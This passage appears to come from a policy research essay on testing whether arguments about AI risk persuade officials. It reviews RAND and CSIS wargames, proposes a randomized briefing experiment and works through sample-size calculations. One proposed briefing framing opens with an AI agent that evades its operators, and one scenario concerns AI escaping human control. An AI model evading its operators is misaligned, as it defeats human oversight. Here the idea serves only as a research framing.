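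These officials asked for practical measures, including agreed thresholds and independent testers. But the scenario was about misuse, and an official could want both measures without fearing anything worse than crime. The exercises therefore provide little evidence about whether European officials find arguments about loss of control convincing.

### What the exercises were built to study

RAND built these exercises to study how governments should respond to a crisis, not to find out which arguments persuade officials. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues' three research questions concern the judgements players need to make, the capabilities they want and the plans they would need.

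The Robot Insurgency report does not describe measuring players' beliefs before and after the exercise, and RAND's summaries of the other scenarios do not mention doing so. The facilitator asks players to look back at the first turn, but asks about their decisions. A player could regret blaming China without changing their opinion about how likely AI is to escape control.

The notes can't fill this gap, because a player who speaks for the Treasury may be giving the Treasury's view rather than their own. Notetakers also record needs that they think a discussion implies, not only those that players state. In Robot Insurgency, RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, so a difference between two groups might come from the scenario's wording.

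Earlier exercises used the same method more for persuasion. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, from the 1990s, describes "Day After" exercises in which senior national security figures and industry representatives worked through an invented crisis involving attacks on information systems. RAND ran them partly to help build a national consensus on strategy. Organisers of exercises with that purpose have good reason to measure whether they persuade people.

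Private exercises are harder for outsiders to check. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing. Defense One (2026), covering what appears to be the same event, reports that organisers asked journalists to leave so lawmakers could speak more candidly. Candour probably improves the discussion, but excluding journalists leaves the public with only the organisers' account. An anonymous questionnaire would have given the organisers figures to publish while protecting the players' anonymity.

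Other researchers already use wargames as experiments. Booth and Reddie design games to collect data from large numbers of human players (*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, 2026). They used one game, SIGNAL, to study how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation, and built another, Tantalus, to study deterrence in cyberspace. Researchers could study AI risk arguments in the same way.

### The missing test

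A useful test would randomly assign officials to hear different framings. Unlike readers of veterans' accounts, the researchers would know which framing each official had heard, and random assignment would make the groups similar on average.

The test could run as follows:

1. Researchers recruit officials from defence, intelligence and diplomacy, including many who have never worked on AI.
2. Several weeks before the briefing, they ask each official how likely AI is to escape human control within ten years. They mix this with questions on other threats, so that the purpose is less obvious.
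3. They assign each official at random to one of two 20-minute briefings. The speaker, the facts about the technology and the proposal (independent testing of AI models before release) are the same in both. One briefing opens with competition with China, and the other with an AI agent that evades its operators.
4. Straight afterwards, the officials answer the first question again and make a policy choice.
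5. Six months later, the researchers repeat the questions and check what the officials have done.

The policy choice should require officials to give something up, because they can easily support testing, faster adoption and stronger networks all together. Researchers could ask them to divide $100 million among the three. To measure later action, researchers could record which officials accepted an offer of draft text for a testing requirement or sent a staff member to a technical session. These measures cover every meaning of "persuaded" except a change of career, which would be too rare to measure.

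A third group that heard a briefing on another subject would show whether either framing works better than none. Without that group, the test can only show which of the two works better.

### How many officials it would take

The size of the test determines which differences it can detect. For two equal groups in which about half of the people agree, a good approximation is

gap ≈ 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*)

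Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and the gap is the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time (80% power). The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84, for 80% power.

The IST survey had 111 respondents, enough for two groups of about 55. The formula gives 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 55) ≈ 0.27, so a test of that size would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 27 percentage points. If one framing persuaded 40% of its listeners, the other would have to persuade 67%, which is a lot to expect from changing only the opening of a briefing.

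The last column below assumes that just under a third of the people invited respond, as in the IST survey.

| Gap to detect | People in each group | Invitations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 points | About 55 | About 350 |
| 20 points | About 100 | About 600 |
| 15 points | About 170 | About 1,100 |
| 10 points | About 390 | About 2,500 |

Researchers who approached officials with no interest in AI would probably need to send more invitations. Some participants would also drop out, and if 30% didn't answer the questions at six months, each group would have to start with about 243 people to keep 170.

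Adjusting for the probability estimates people gave before the briefing would reduce the sample needed. If those estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the ones given afterward, the required sample would be roughly half as large, because 1 − 0.7² is about 0.5.

Testing exercises would take more people than testing briefings, because players in the same room influence one another. If each run has 12 players and their answers have a modest correlation of 0.1, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Each group would then need about 360 people (30 runs) instead of 170, so comparing two versions of a scenario would take 60 runs. That is a large programme for most organisations, but RAND has already run hundreds of exercises. RAND could answer much of the question by assigning players to scenarios at random and giving them a short questionnaire before and after, provided that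 enough of the players were officials.

If a small test finds no difference between framings, advocates might wrongly conclude that the choice of framing doesn't matter. With 55 people in each group, the test would miss a real gap of 15 points about two times in three.

### Signs of false success

Until someone runs such a test, speakers have to judge their own briefings, and they can easily be too generous. Orpheus and hath point out that congressional staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, so none of them would tell a speaker that the meeting had wasted their time. Orpheus gave more weight to staff who sent follow-up questions, introduced colleagues or shared work their office was drafting. These responses are informative because only a minority of the meetings led to any of them. Orpheus met two members of Congress through such introductions.

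Gratitude can also mislead a speaker because a staff member who is glad that somebody else is working on AI risk may have been persuaded both that the danger is real and that it is being handled. The speaker could check for this by asking what the office itself would do in the next month.

Agreement can also fade. In a 2011 study of television advertisements for the governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues found a strong effect on voters' preferences that mostly disappeared within about a week. Persuasion can last longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2016 that ten-minute doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Neither study involved officials or AI, but they show why a survey at the end of a briefing isn't enough. Suppose 40% of officials who had no briefing support a testing rule, compared with 60% straight after a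 briefing and 45% six months later. A speaker who ran only the first survey would claim a gain of 20 points, but the gain after six months would be 5 points.

The most serious false success is support for a policy the speaker didn't want, such as the sabotage that many players favoured in Cyber Surprise. Before presenting any proposal, a speaker can check for this by asking listeners to write down what they would advise the president to do. If most write that the United States must build the system first, they have understood that AI is powerful, but the speaker has not yet given them a reason to slow down or test the system.
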